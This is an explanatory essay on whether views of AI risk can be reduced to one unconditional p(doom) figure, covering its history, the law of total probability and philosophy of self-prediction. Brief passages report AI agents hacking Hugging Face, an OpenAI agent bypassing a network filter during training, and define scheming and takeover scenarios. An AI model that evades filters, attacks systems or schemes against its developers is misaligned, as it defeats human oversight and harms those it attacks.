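# Arguments against reducing views on AI risk to a single unconditional probability of doom

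## What an unconditional doom number is and how people came to ask for it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. People usually give it as a single percentage, with no conditions and often no date. The phrase started as shorthand on an internet forum, spread through the AI industry and into the press in 2023, and became widely debated in public in September 2026. Critics object that one figure mixes a forecast of the danger with a guess about how people will respond, and that a listener cannot tell which outcome or date the speaker means. Some also doubt that anyone has a sound basis for such a figure. Defenders reply that a rough number is more informative than "I am worried".

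### What the words mean

P(doom) is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers to AI safety, points out that a person who says 20% does not mean that doom has followed in 20% of past cases, since there are none. Someone with a credence of 0.2, or 20%, in an event thinks 20p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. For human extinction the ticket is imaginary, because nobody would be left to collect, and for the same reason nobody can score these numbers afterwards the way a weather forecaster's can be scored. The explainer also warns that the word "doom" can suggest the outcome is fated. The number is the probability that a catastrophe happens, not the probability that it is unavoidable.

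An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, in which people live on but can never regain a say in what happens to them. *AI takeover* means that AI systems that do not share human aims come to control the world, whether or not people survive. A permanent takeover that left millions of people alive would count as doom for a speaker who means existential catastrophe, but not for one who means only extinction. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if a group of people used AI to design a pathogen. People who give a probability of doom seldom say which of these they mean.

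Most arguments for a high number concern systems stronger than today's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them at it. The worry is that such a system might pursue a goal its makers specified badly or never intended, and treat human oversight as an obstacle. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes one feared route, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build stronger versions of itself before people understand what they have. If the resulting system did not share human goals, people would have less chance of noticing or containing it.

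### From a sceptic's forum comment to the front page

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and the long-term risks of technology. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He was criticising end-of-the-world predictions in general, including the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*, and he suspected that people get attention by giving frightening numbers. In 2010 he applied the term to AI, remarking that an organisation that raises money to prevent doom may be the wrong place to ask how likely doom is.

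Tyler later said that he began using the term in about 2009, and the dated comment supports this. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the Canadian outlet L'Express, also supports it, reporting that the *New York Times* in 2023 traced the phrase to a Boston programmer in 2009. Earlier unrecorded uses are possible.

For the next eleven years the phrase is hard to find in public, though people were already asking for the number. In May 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered questions about AI risk for LessWrong and gave a range of roughly 5% to 50%. The next known use of the term is in a typed conversation between Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The conversation was part of a set of discussions that MIRI organised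 in late 2021. MIRI dates it to 6–14 November and published the log in March 2022.

In that log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the two men discussed a story about an AI that learns from video games, internet text and practical tasks until it starts trying to manipulate people. Shah could see how this led to catastrophe if the programmers did not worry at the early warning sign. He added that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", though it did not feel to him like the main issue. A crux is a question whose answer would change the mind of one side in a disagreement, so Shah thought the number might depend on whether an AI company's staff would take fright in time. Neither man defined p(doom), which suggests that their circle already used the term.

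The term spread beyond that circle in 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google that spring and publicly warned about the technology, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, also issued warnings. By July, AI experts were asking one another "What's your p(doom)?", the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported in *AI's dark in-joke* (2023). The article's explanation of the term covered both an AI that turns on humanity of its own accord and one that somebody deploys against humanity. Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates*, made the question a recurring segment and the show's tagline. In 2024, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records.

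The number reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him on X and gave a percentage. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction, and reported that the question had reached lawmakers and investors.

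The *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream". He was unsure why this post had struck such a nerve when insiders had issued similar warnings before, but guessed that the timing mattered because the public had recently learned that AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2026, two long-standing critics of p(doom) estimates reposted their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because, they said, talk of p(doom) now drives public debate and policy attention to an unprecedented degree.

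### Four figures

Hubinger's post put the probability that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". This figure is better specified than most because it includes an outcome and a period, but it isn't conditional on what companies or governments do in the meantime. Reporters did not always repeat it accurately. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gave the correct period in its article but shortened it to "this decade" in the summary above, which moves the deadline about six years earlier. L'Express credited the 10% to Coxon.

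Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. As Harford reports it, the estimate has no time frame or condition attached. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Hinton gave 10–20% as his view after allowing for the opinions of others, and more than 50% as his own independent impression. A headline could report either figure as his p(doom).

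Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios quoted him in September 2025. That phrase could mean extinction or something much less severe. TechRadar reported in April 2024 that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put the risk below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Taken at face value, Amodei's number is more than 2,500 times LeCun's, but LeCun's came before two years of rapid progress in AI and may not reflect his current view.

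Such a large gap between people who know the technology well is a reason to ask where their numbers come from. Axios stated that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for measuring the accuracy of expert forecasts, in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Those numbers may be no better founded than Hubinger's, but each comes with a death toll and a date. The project also forecasts much smaller disasters, which would leave survivors who could check the forecasts.

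### The sum behind the number

None of the four figures comes with a statement of what people will do about the danger, yet each depends on it. The link is a standard result in probability theory, the *law of total probability*. In words: the probability of doom equals the probability of each possible response to the risk, multiplied by the probability of doom given that response, added up over all the responses. In symbols:

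$$P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(R_i)\,P(D \mid R_i)$$

Here $D$ is the event that doom happens, $P(D)$ is its probability, and $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$ are the $n$ possible responses. $P(R_i)$ is the probability that people make response $i$, and $P(D \mid R_i)$ is the probability of doom given that they do. The sign $\sum$ means adding the products for every $i$ from 1 to $n$.

The result follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which $P(R_i)\,P(D \mid R_i)$ is the probability that response $i$ and doom both happen. If the list of responses is complete and no two can happen together, every outcome that ends in doom includes exactly one response, so the sum counts each outcome once. If two responses can overlap, the sum counts some outcomes twice, and if the list has gaps, the sum misses some.

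Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees three possibilities:

| Response | Probability of the response | Probability of doom given the response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race with no binding limits | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Governments enforce safety rules | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| The major powers agree to halt | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.191 |

This forecaster's p(doom) is about 19%. Few people who state a number have filled in such a table. The law requires only that their beliefs be consistent, so someone who accepted all six inputs but gave a p(doom) of 40% would be contradicting themselves.

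An unconditional estimate gives only the total of this sum, so a listener who hears "19%" learns the figure in the bottom right-hand corner of the table but not the rows behind it. Two people can both say 45% and still disagree about the danger and the likely response to it.

Speakers sometimes state one of the components behind their number. The pseudonymous creator of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, known as 15, wrote on 10 September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was below 1%, explaining that they expected humanity to always find ways to intervene. That estimate is about $P(R_i)$ at least as much as about AI, so someone who thought unchecked AI extremely dangerous could arrive at the same figure.

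The law holds for any complete list of alternatives, not just responses. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *stop talking about p doom* proposed splitting the number into the probability that AGI arrives and the probability of doom given that it does. If AI short of AGI poses almost no existential risk, p(doom) is roughly the product of the two.

Bengio's July 2023 probability of doom, around 20%, drew on other estimates, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. These two multiply to more than 25%, so some further consideration must have lowered his total. Someone who heard only "20%" wouldn't have known to ask about it.

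How much the information missing from a single number matters is partly a question for probability theory and the philosophy of forecasting, and partly an empirical one. Survey researchers have varied the wording of the question, forecasters have published estimates broken down by outcome, date and policy, and tournament organisers have put people who disagree into the same exercise to see where their disagreements lie. Scenario writers, and the researchers and executives who decline to give a figure, provide evidence about what people can usefully say without one.

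## How one number mixes the danger with the response to it

Two people can give the same p(doom) and want opposite policies. Suppose speaker A puts the risk of doom at 10% if the major powers sign a strict international agreement on AI and at 60% if they don't, and gives the agreement a 30% chance. By the law of total probability, A's unconditional estimate is

$$0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 0.45$$

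Speaker B thinks the risk is 45% with or without the agreement, so B's overall estimate is 45% however likely B thinks the agreement is. If an interviewer asks the two speakers for their p(doom), both say 45%.

A and B disagree about whether the agreement is worthwhile. A thinks it would cut the risk by 50 percentage points and would presumably accept a lot of expense and delayed progress to get it. B thinks it wouldn't reduce the risk at all, so any expense or delay would be pointless. B may be just as frightened as A, but expect the signatories to cheat or the danger to come from something the agreement doesn't cover.

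Write $q$ for the probability of the agreement, $a$ for the risk with it and $b$ for the risk without it. Then

$$P(D) = qa + (1-q)b$$

and raising $q$ by some amount $\Delta q$ changes the total by $\Delta q\,(a-b)$. For A, $a-b$ is −0.50, so diplomats who raised the chance of an agreement from 30% to 40% would lower A's p(doom) by five points, to 40%. For B, $a-b$ is zero and the diplomats achieve nothing. Anyone deciding whether to push for the agreement needs the gap between $a$ and $b$, and can't recover it from the total, which is one equation with three unknowns.

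People who agree about the danger from AI can also give different totals. Speaker C agrees with A about everything to do with AI, but has more faith in governments and gives the agreement an 80% chance. C's total is 0.08 + 0.12, or 20%.

| Speaker | Chance of agreement | Risk with it | Risk without it | p(doom) | Risk the agreement removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 60% | 45% | 50 points |
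| B | any | 45% | 45% | 45% | none |
| C | 80% | 10% | 60% | 20% | 50 points |

A and C hold the same view on whether the agreement would help, and B holds the opposite view. An audience that hears only 45%, 45% and 20% will instead assume that A and B are on the same side and that C is the optimist.

All this assumes that speakers have averaged over the possible responses. One participant in an online argument about the number suspected that many have not, and instead give the risk if nobody does anything. In that case, A would say 60%. The participant had no survey to back this up, but a listener can't rule it out unless the speaker states the condition.

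### How hard the problem is, and how well people will handle it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments did much to persuade people that the risk is high, also dislikes the number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he listed his reasons. Two of them apply directly to A and B. He argued that the useful quantity is the probability of doom conditional on some action, and that people with the same number can have very different models of what would happen. He suggested asking people instead for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. That question would distinguish A from B, since A could name the agreement and B would have to name something else.

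One commenter asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant: a treaty enforced through the United Nations, American regulation, or a course of action for the leaders of the top AI companies. The commenter also asked why it had to be a single policy, since several that are insufficient alone might be enough together. Another pointed out that policies change the probability of extinction without eliminating it, and asked whether "prevent" meant bringing the risk down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. A's strict agreement still leaves a 10% chance of doom, so it's unclear whether A can offer it as an answer.

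A questioner could fix most of this by saying who acts and how much risk is tolerable. The harder problem is that the answer doesn't cover whether the policy will happen. A and C would both name the agreement, though C expects it to happen and A doesn't. Someone choosing which research to fund next year would want to know which of them is right.

The LessWrong writer who posted Yudkowsky's thread preferred to keep probabilities but split them. The writer argued that how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it are fairly different questions. In the writer's view, people should at least separate the probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the probability of doom all things considered. Otherwise, the writer thought, people tend to use the number to express a mood or an allegiance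 more than a prediction.

Judging the danger and predicting the response to it take different expertise. A machine-learning researcher may know a great deal about whether current training methods produce systems that do what their makers intend, but no more than an ordinary newspaper reader about whether the US and China will reach a deal. If that researcher puts the probability of doom at 45%, the figure combines an expert judgement with an amateur one, and listeners can't weight them differently.

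One commenter objected that people will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist at the time, not present ones, so the first of the two probabilities could drastically overstate the risk, and somebody is bound to quote it as a forecast. The objection is fair, and it exposes a weakness in the split. How good safety techniques are by the time they matter depends partly on how much companies and governments spend on them, and that spending is part of the response, so an estimate of how difficult safety is needs a date.

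People who work on the problem sometimes split the probability more finely. A commenter in the same discussion, writing about how to prevent AI takeover, described constantly thinking about the risk conditional on whether *scheming* arises, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them, and on whether the leading AI company is responsible and has a three-year lead over its rivals. A company can choose what to do with a lead, but nobody directly chooses whether scheming arises. If each condition is either true or false, this gives four probabilities of takeover, and a strategy that works in one case may be useless in another. Another comment defended asking for an overall probability of takeover, while granting that it is "downstream of the decision-relevant variables".

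A single p(doom) also makes it hard to see why somebody has changed their mind. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that its writer's p(doom) fell from about 5% to something like 1% over a couple of years. The post distinguishes the risk that AI poses to any civilisation roughly like ours from the risk to us, given where we stood in 2015 and where we stand now. The first depends mostly on how hard AI is to handle, while the second also depends on the particular companies and governments that have to handle it. One reader replied that it wasn't clear why the listed considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%. One of those considerations was whether AI can keep growing on trend given the cost of chips and energy, which concerns neither how controllable AI is nor how people respond to the danger.

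The writer had spent about half an hour on the post and offered the figures as vibes, so it would be unfair to demand a calculation. But a fivefold fall is large, and the post paired it with the policy view that AI was an issue to focus on and understand, but not necessarily to slow down in the next two years. A reader who wanted to dispute that view would need to know which part of the estimate had changed.

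One remedy is to ask people what they have learned instead of asking for their overall probability. A 2026 essay by a LessWrong writer who had been a guest on *Doom Debates* illustrates this with an invented pessimist. He starts out believing, more from temperament than evidence, that the odds of human extinction in his lifetime are 99 to 1. Then he learns of a promising technique for making AI share human aims, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. His probability has dropped from 99% to 90%, so an interviewer who asks only for his p(doom) will conclude that he is very gloomy. Asking what changed his mind would reveal evidence strong enough to cut the odds of extinction by a factor of 11. Someone who started at even odds and gave the evidence the same weight would end at 1 to 11, or about 8%.

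### The charge of fatalism

The same essay argues that the number is harmful as well as incomplete. People who hear an unconditional probability of doom may conclude that things will go well, that they will go badly, or that the outcome is up to chance, and none of these conclusions gives them a reason to act. The writer had met people who gave a low p(doom) because they thought charging ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity would surely slow down. Their low estimates encourage others to relax, even though they themselves believe unchecked AI is very dangerous.

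Speaker C puts the risk at 20% because C expects governments to reach an agreement. Ministers who hear "20%" might feel reassured and let the talks drift. If that cut the chance of an agreement from 80% to 30%, the risk would rise to 45% by C's own estimates. Publishing the forecast would then have made it wrong, though it was sound when C made it.

Gloomy forecasts can do similar damage. When the head of a company or a country says that rivals will never slow down, the rivals may reasonably conclude that the speaker doesn't intend to slow down either. The essay compares this to a husband who tells his wife there is an 8% chance that they will divorce within five years. She takes this to mean that he doubts the marriage and answers with 14%, which makes him raise his own figure, and so on. The couple would do better to talk about what might break up the marriage, or to ask each other whether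 they want to stay married. The writer still thought that people without power could usefully ask themselves, quietly, whether humanity will decide to slow down. The writer objected to stating the answer in public without a condition, and in a later comment applied the same point to climate change, where a forecast of two degrees of warming should begin with something like "if we keep going down this path".

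A commenter on *stop talking about p doom* made the same complaint from the listener's side. Because the number isn't conditional on the response, the commenter wrote, it creates "a sense of fatalistic futility", as if it were a quantitative fact of nature like the Planck constant, which no government can change. Another participant brought up the Doomsday Clock, whose hands the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves towards midnight when it judges the world to be in more danger. This participant argued that the clock worked because everyone understood it as a demand that politicians change course, without needing to accept it as a valid probability.

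These critics support their claim that hearing a number makes people passive with examples rather than experiments, and at least one example points the other way. A forecaster who replied to the 2026 essay said that watching their own p(doom) rise from 70% to 80% made them think extra hard about whether there was something more helpful to do. When it later fell to 60%, the forecaster felt more confident that the work could have its intended effect. But forecasters are used to revising probabilities, and a member of the public who reads "45%" in a headline may react quite differently.

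The most direct reply to the charge is that people can expect to fail and still try to succeed. Another commenter on the essay, who takes a pessimistic view of AI, imagined the captain of a high-school football team about to play an exhibition match against top professionals. The captain should try hard to win and look for unorthodox strategies, but would be foolish to expect to win. The commenter added that good chief executives are brutally honest about whether a plan will work and keep looking for a better one. The commenter also conceded that most people confuse a gloomy forecast with giving up, which might make the forecast bad public messaging.

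The captain's example shows that a high p(doom) doesn't have to make someone a fatalist, so the critics overstate their case on that point. (Whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices is a separate question.) But the example doesn't answer the complaint that one number mixes the danger with the response to it. "We have a 2% chance" may be accurate, but it doesn't help the team choose between an ordinary game plan and a strange one. The captain needs to know the chance of winning with each plan. Similarly, A and B would have to give the probability of doom under each response before anyone could tell their views apart.

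### A year in which the response kept changing

In 2026 anyone who had guessed in January how people would respond to the danger had to revise the guess several times.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it rewrote the policy containing that pledge, and Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A forecaster who had relied on the pledge had reason to think a race was more likely, although the rewrite changed nothing about the technology.

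By August, companies were pausing some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI did this because an agent had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot.

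Dario Amodei had meanwhile published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump promised the same day not to hold the industry back.

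None of this comes close to the strict international agreement in A's calculation. The August pauses were voluntary and lasted weeks, and the companies can lift them when they like. A sceptic could reasonably decide that the chance of a binding agreement had hardly moved since January. But the companies' behaviour did change, in both directions, within nine months, so an unrevised total from January rests on an outdated guess about their conduct.

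The same incidents were also evidence about the danger. Agents that break into another company's systems during a test give a forecaster grounds to think unchecked AI riskier than before, and they also frighten companies and governments into acting. Suppose that A, after the summer, raises the risk without an agreement from 60% to 80%, leaves the risk with one at 10%, and raises the chance of an agreement from 30% to 50%. A's new total is

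$$0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45$$

A's p(doom) is still 45%, even though A now thinks that unchecked AI is considerably more dangerous, that governments are more likely to act, and that an agreement would reduce the risk by 70 percentage points, up from 50.

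## Whether people can forecast an outcome that their own choices affect

Suppose that speaker A, who puts p(doom) at 45%, is elected head of government. A's figure depended on a 30% chance that the major powers would sign a strict agreement on AI. Suppose A got that 30% by multiplying a guessed 40% chance that A's own country would sign by a guessed 75% chance that the others would follow if it did. Now A has to decide whether to sign, and it's unclear what the 40% means when the decision is A's own.

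Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that someone deciding what to do can't also assign probabilities to the options, a thesis Isaac Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction." If they are right, A can still say how likely doom is if the country signs (22.5%) and if it doesn't (60%). But until A decides, A has no probability of signing with which to weight the two figures, and so no unconditional p(doom).

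The thesis covers only a person's own options, and only while that person is weighing them. A newspaper can estimate the probability that A will sign, and A can estimate the probability of what A will do about a different treaty in three years. Few people would dispute that someone choosing between red and white wine must regard both as possible. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defended the stronger claim that the chooser should not assign a probability to either option, not even 50%.

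### A bet that the bettor can settle

The main argument starts from the usual measure of a credence, which is the price someone thinks fair for a £1 ticket on the event. This works for rain, which buying a ticket doesn't affect. It fails when the ticket is on the buyer's own act, because buying it can make the buyer more likely to act.

Spohn's argument can be illustrated with invented prices. A diner values a glass of white wine at £12 and a glass of red at £10. A friend offers her a ticket that costs £1 and pays £5 if she orders the red. She should buy it and order the red, since £10 plus a £4 profit is more than £12. If the ticket instead costs 1p and pays £1, she should refuse it and order the white, since £10 plus 99p is less than £12. Yet the second ticket offers much better odds, costing 1p per £1 of payout instead of 20p. Anyone willing to pay 20p for a £1 ticket on rain would also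 pay 1p for it. No credence in "I will order the red" fits both of the diner's decisions, because they depend only on whether the profit exceeds the £2 by which she prefers the white.

Levi asked how much the diner would pay for a £1 ticket on the white, the wine she prefers. She can order the white whenever she likes, so buying the ticket at any price below £1 guarantees her a profit, and her fair price is £1. If her fair price is her credence, she is certain that she will order the white. But then she no longer regards the red as a real possibility and has nothing left to decide. Levi objected that rules for choosing well would then never exclude any option, because the only options still considered possible would be the best ones, though he didn't claim that this was a contradiction.

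Spohn also argued that the probabilities would be useless even if they existed. The diner picks whichever wine she likes best, and the chance that she will pick it doesn't enter the calculation.

### Which step the critics reject

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, rejected the step that equates a credence with a betting price. He granted that when the offer of a bet changes how likely the event is, the price no longer measures the probability. To him, this showed only that probabilities and bets are less closely linked than people had thought. He also objected to Levi's £1 price, because a diner with any doubt that she would go through with ordering the white might not pay £1 for a ticket that returns at most £1.

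Levi answered that a diner with such doubts doesn't control what she orders. She is a spectator of her own behaviour, so his thesis doesn't apply to her. This answer preserves the thesis but limits it to what the agent controls. A controls whether A signs the agreement, but not whether parliament ratifies it or the next government honours it. Even on Levi's terms, A could give probabilities for those, and most of what people mean by "how the world will respond to AI" is also outside the forecaster's control.

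The Australian philosopher Alan Hájek attacked the thesis most fully, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Like Rabinowicz, he denied that a credence is a betting price, and he gave an example that doesn't involve a decision. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if somebody promised him a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop sharply. The bet affects whether he falls asleep, so it can't measure how confident he was before anyone offered it.

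He also denied that someone who is certain she will choose well must be certain what she will choose. The diner may know that she will order the better wine and still need a few minutes to work out which one that is, and until then both remain possible. She has plenty of evidence about what she will order, because she knows what she ordered last time and can notice a slight leaning towards the red that nobody else can see.

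One of Hájek's objections to the thesis matters a great deal for p(doom). Suppose a man is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife worrying either, or for anything else that depends on the choice. For A this includes doom, and the most that A could say is that the risk lies between 22.5% and 60%. Hájek gave this implication as a reason to reject the thesis. A critic of p(doom) might welcome it, but it applies only to the few people whose choices matter as much as A's.

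The decision theorist James Joyce rejected Spohn's claim that these probabilities have no use. His papers of 2002 and 2007 describe deciding as becoming more confident that one will make a particular choice. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) examines this account in detail. As the diner comes to see the white as the better choice, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Becoming more confident of something because one likes it is ordinarily wishful thinking, but she is entitled to this belief because it makes itself true. Joyce agreed with Spohn that reasoning from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this" is always a mistake. A laboratory head who argued that the company should race because it will probably race anyway would be making that mistake. Arguing that the company should race because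 its *rivals* probably will may also be a bad argument, but for a different reason, since the speaker doesn't choose what the rivals do.

*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) argues that much of the dispute is about words. It defends a version of the thesis that people cannot assign probabilities to their own choices while making them, but denies that gaps in a person's probabilities cause the problems Hájek feared. In its example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is still thinking it over. A constable who reports that she is 75% confident misleads his superior, but he has no better figure to give, because she has not yet settled on a new credence. Anyone who takes time to think has such gaps. Deciding is a similar kind of updating, so it leaves a similar gap.

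They add that the gap has a deeper cause when people predict their own choices. A landlady asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it. The only sensible way to answer the second question is to answer the first. A phone could predict his breakfast from his past orders, but its estimate wouldn't be his decision, and he would still be responsible for the order.

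A government may have advisers who forecast what the cabinet will do. Whether their forecast counts as the government's own credence depends on what one means by "the government", and Liu and Price expect these disputes to depend on questions of this sort. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the thesis as a claim about which predictions it is rational to *take into account* while deciding. That version is easier to accept than a ban on having the probabilities at all, and Levi came close to it when he conceded that a chooser could hold them coherently but called them useless for deliberation. So A may privately believe that there is a 40% chance of signing, but can't sensibly use the 40%, or the 45% that depends on it, to decide whether to sign.

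### Why most people can ignore the problem

The same dispute came up on LessWrong in 2026, in the comments on the essay that compared p(doom) to a husband's forecast of divorce. The essay's example was the probability that a reader would say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next sixty seconds. According to the essay, an eavesdropper might reasonably estimate this, but the reader should instead ask, "What do I want to say?" One commenter replied that the probability was near zero, because they were typing, alone in the room, and had no reason to speak. In the commenter's view, this estimate already accounted for the option of speaking, and the same was true of p(doom).

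The essay's writer agreed that people can have a probability for something they control, but said that the commenter had decided not to speak and then reported that decision as a near-zero forecast. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London, makes a related distinction. Deciding, like predicting, gives people a view of their own future, but that view rests on their reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely. In the paper's example, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts the walk without having decided on it.

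A probability near zero is an easy case, because the commenter had nothing to weigh up. The commenter's better argument was their estimate that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and worst things they might do. In A's original calculation, an agreement lowers the risk by 50 points, so a change of 0.01 points in p(doom) corresponds to a change of 0.02 points in the chance of an agreement, or one in 5,000. Very few private citizens could change that chance by more. For everyone else, the philosophical problem is real but tiny, because their p(doom) rounds to the same number whatever they choose.

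Another participant, who had heard the same reply in person, thought the best answer was that many people's choices are correlated. If a million people reason about AI in much the same way, each of them is in effect deciding for the group. Even if each could shift p(doom) by only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, all million acting alike would shift it by ten points, provided their effects added up.

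Whether any one of them may claim those ten points depends on one's theory of choice. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act brings about, and one person's letter to a politician doesn't cause a stranger to write another. Someone who also counts what an act indicates about similar people will give the letter more weight, and one commenter said that the "one person can't matter" reply simply assumed the causal view. Others doubted that similar people's choices were strongly correlated. One argued that the correlation weakens quickly as two ways of thinking diverge, and another answered that minds with a common origin, or that talk to one another, stay alike. Nobody measured the correlation, and the example uses a million people only to show how much depends on it. A campaign can matter even on the causal view, because its members persuade one another by ordinary means.

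Spohn and Levi's thesis can also rule out probabilities for other people's choices when those are correlated with one's own. Hájek imagined a twin who will choose whatever he chooses, and pointed out that on this thesis he could have no probability for the twin's choice either. A citizen who accepted the thesis and believed that a million others would decide as she did would lose her p(doom), just as a head of government would.

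### The same 45% in three jobs

Without the correlation, how a person can use a probability depends mostly on how much of it they control. The three people in the table all start with A's original inputs and all say 45%. The bystander's range is the commenter's estimate, and the other figures are invented.

| Who says 45% | Chance of an agreement, from worst conduct to best | p(doom), from worst conduct to best |
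|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 29.99% to 30.01% | 45% either way |
| Laboratory head | 20% to 40% | 50% to 40% |
| Head of government | 0% to 75% | 60% to 22.5% |

The bystander can treat 45% like a weather forecast and use it to decide how to live. The laboratory head's figure varies by ten points depending on whether the company lobbies for or against the agreement. The table understates this person's influence, because a laboratory's own safety work changes the risk with or without an agreement. One LessWrong commenter thought that influence would become more concentrated if companies used their strongest systems internally, out of public view. Dario Amodei was in the laboratory head's position when he said that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, so a listener could fairly have asked how much of that figure depended on his own decisions.

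The head of government's 45% is an average of two futures, weighted by a guess about which one she will choose. That is a good estimate for a foreign diplomat, who also has to guess. If she announces it herself, the diplomat will infer a 40% chance that she signs and plan accordingly.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In a June 2025 interview, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected a high risk from AI to reduce itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he refers to a "self-modulating aspect" and says he is optimistic about p(doom) because he has "a lot of faith in humanity rising up to meet that moment". He also seems to have called the underlying risk high, but the transcript is ambiguous. It reads "that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which becomes an admission that the risk is high if he paused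 after "mean". The trade publication PPC Land read it that way in *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025), which summarises his argument as a claim that people tend to coordinate when something threatens them. Pichai was talking about humanity's response as an observer would, although he runs one of the companies that would have to respond.

His idea can be put in numbers. Let $x$ be the risk that a trusted forecaster publishes, and let $q(x)$ be the chance of an agreement once people have heard it. With A's original figures for the risk with and without an agreement, the true risk becomes

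$$f(x) = 0.10\,q(x) + 0.60\,(1-q(x)) = 0.60 - 0.50\,q(x)$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that fear makes the chance of an agreement equal to the published risk, so $q(x)=x$. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the alarm brings the true risk down to 30%. If she then publishes 30%, people relax and the risk goes back up to 45%. Only a forecast of 40%, the solution of $x = 0.60 - 0.50x$, stays true after people have heard it.

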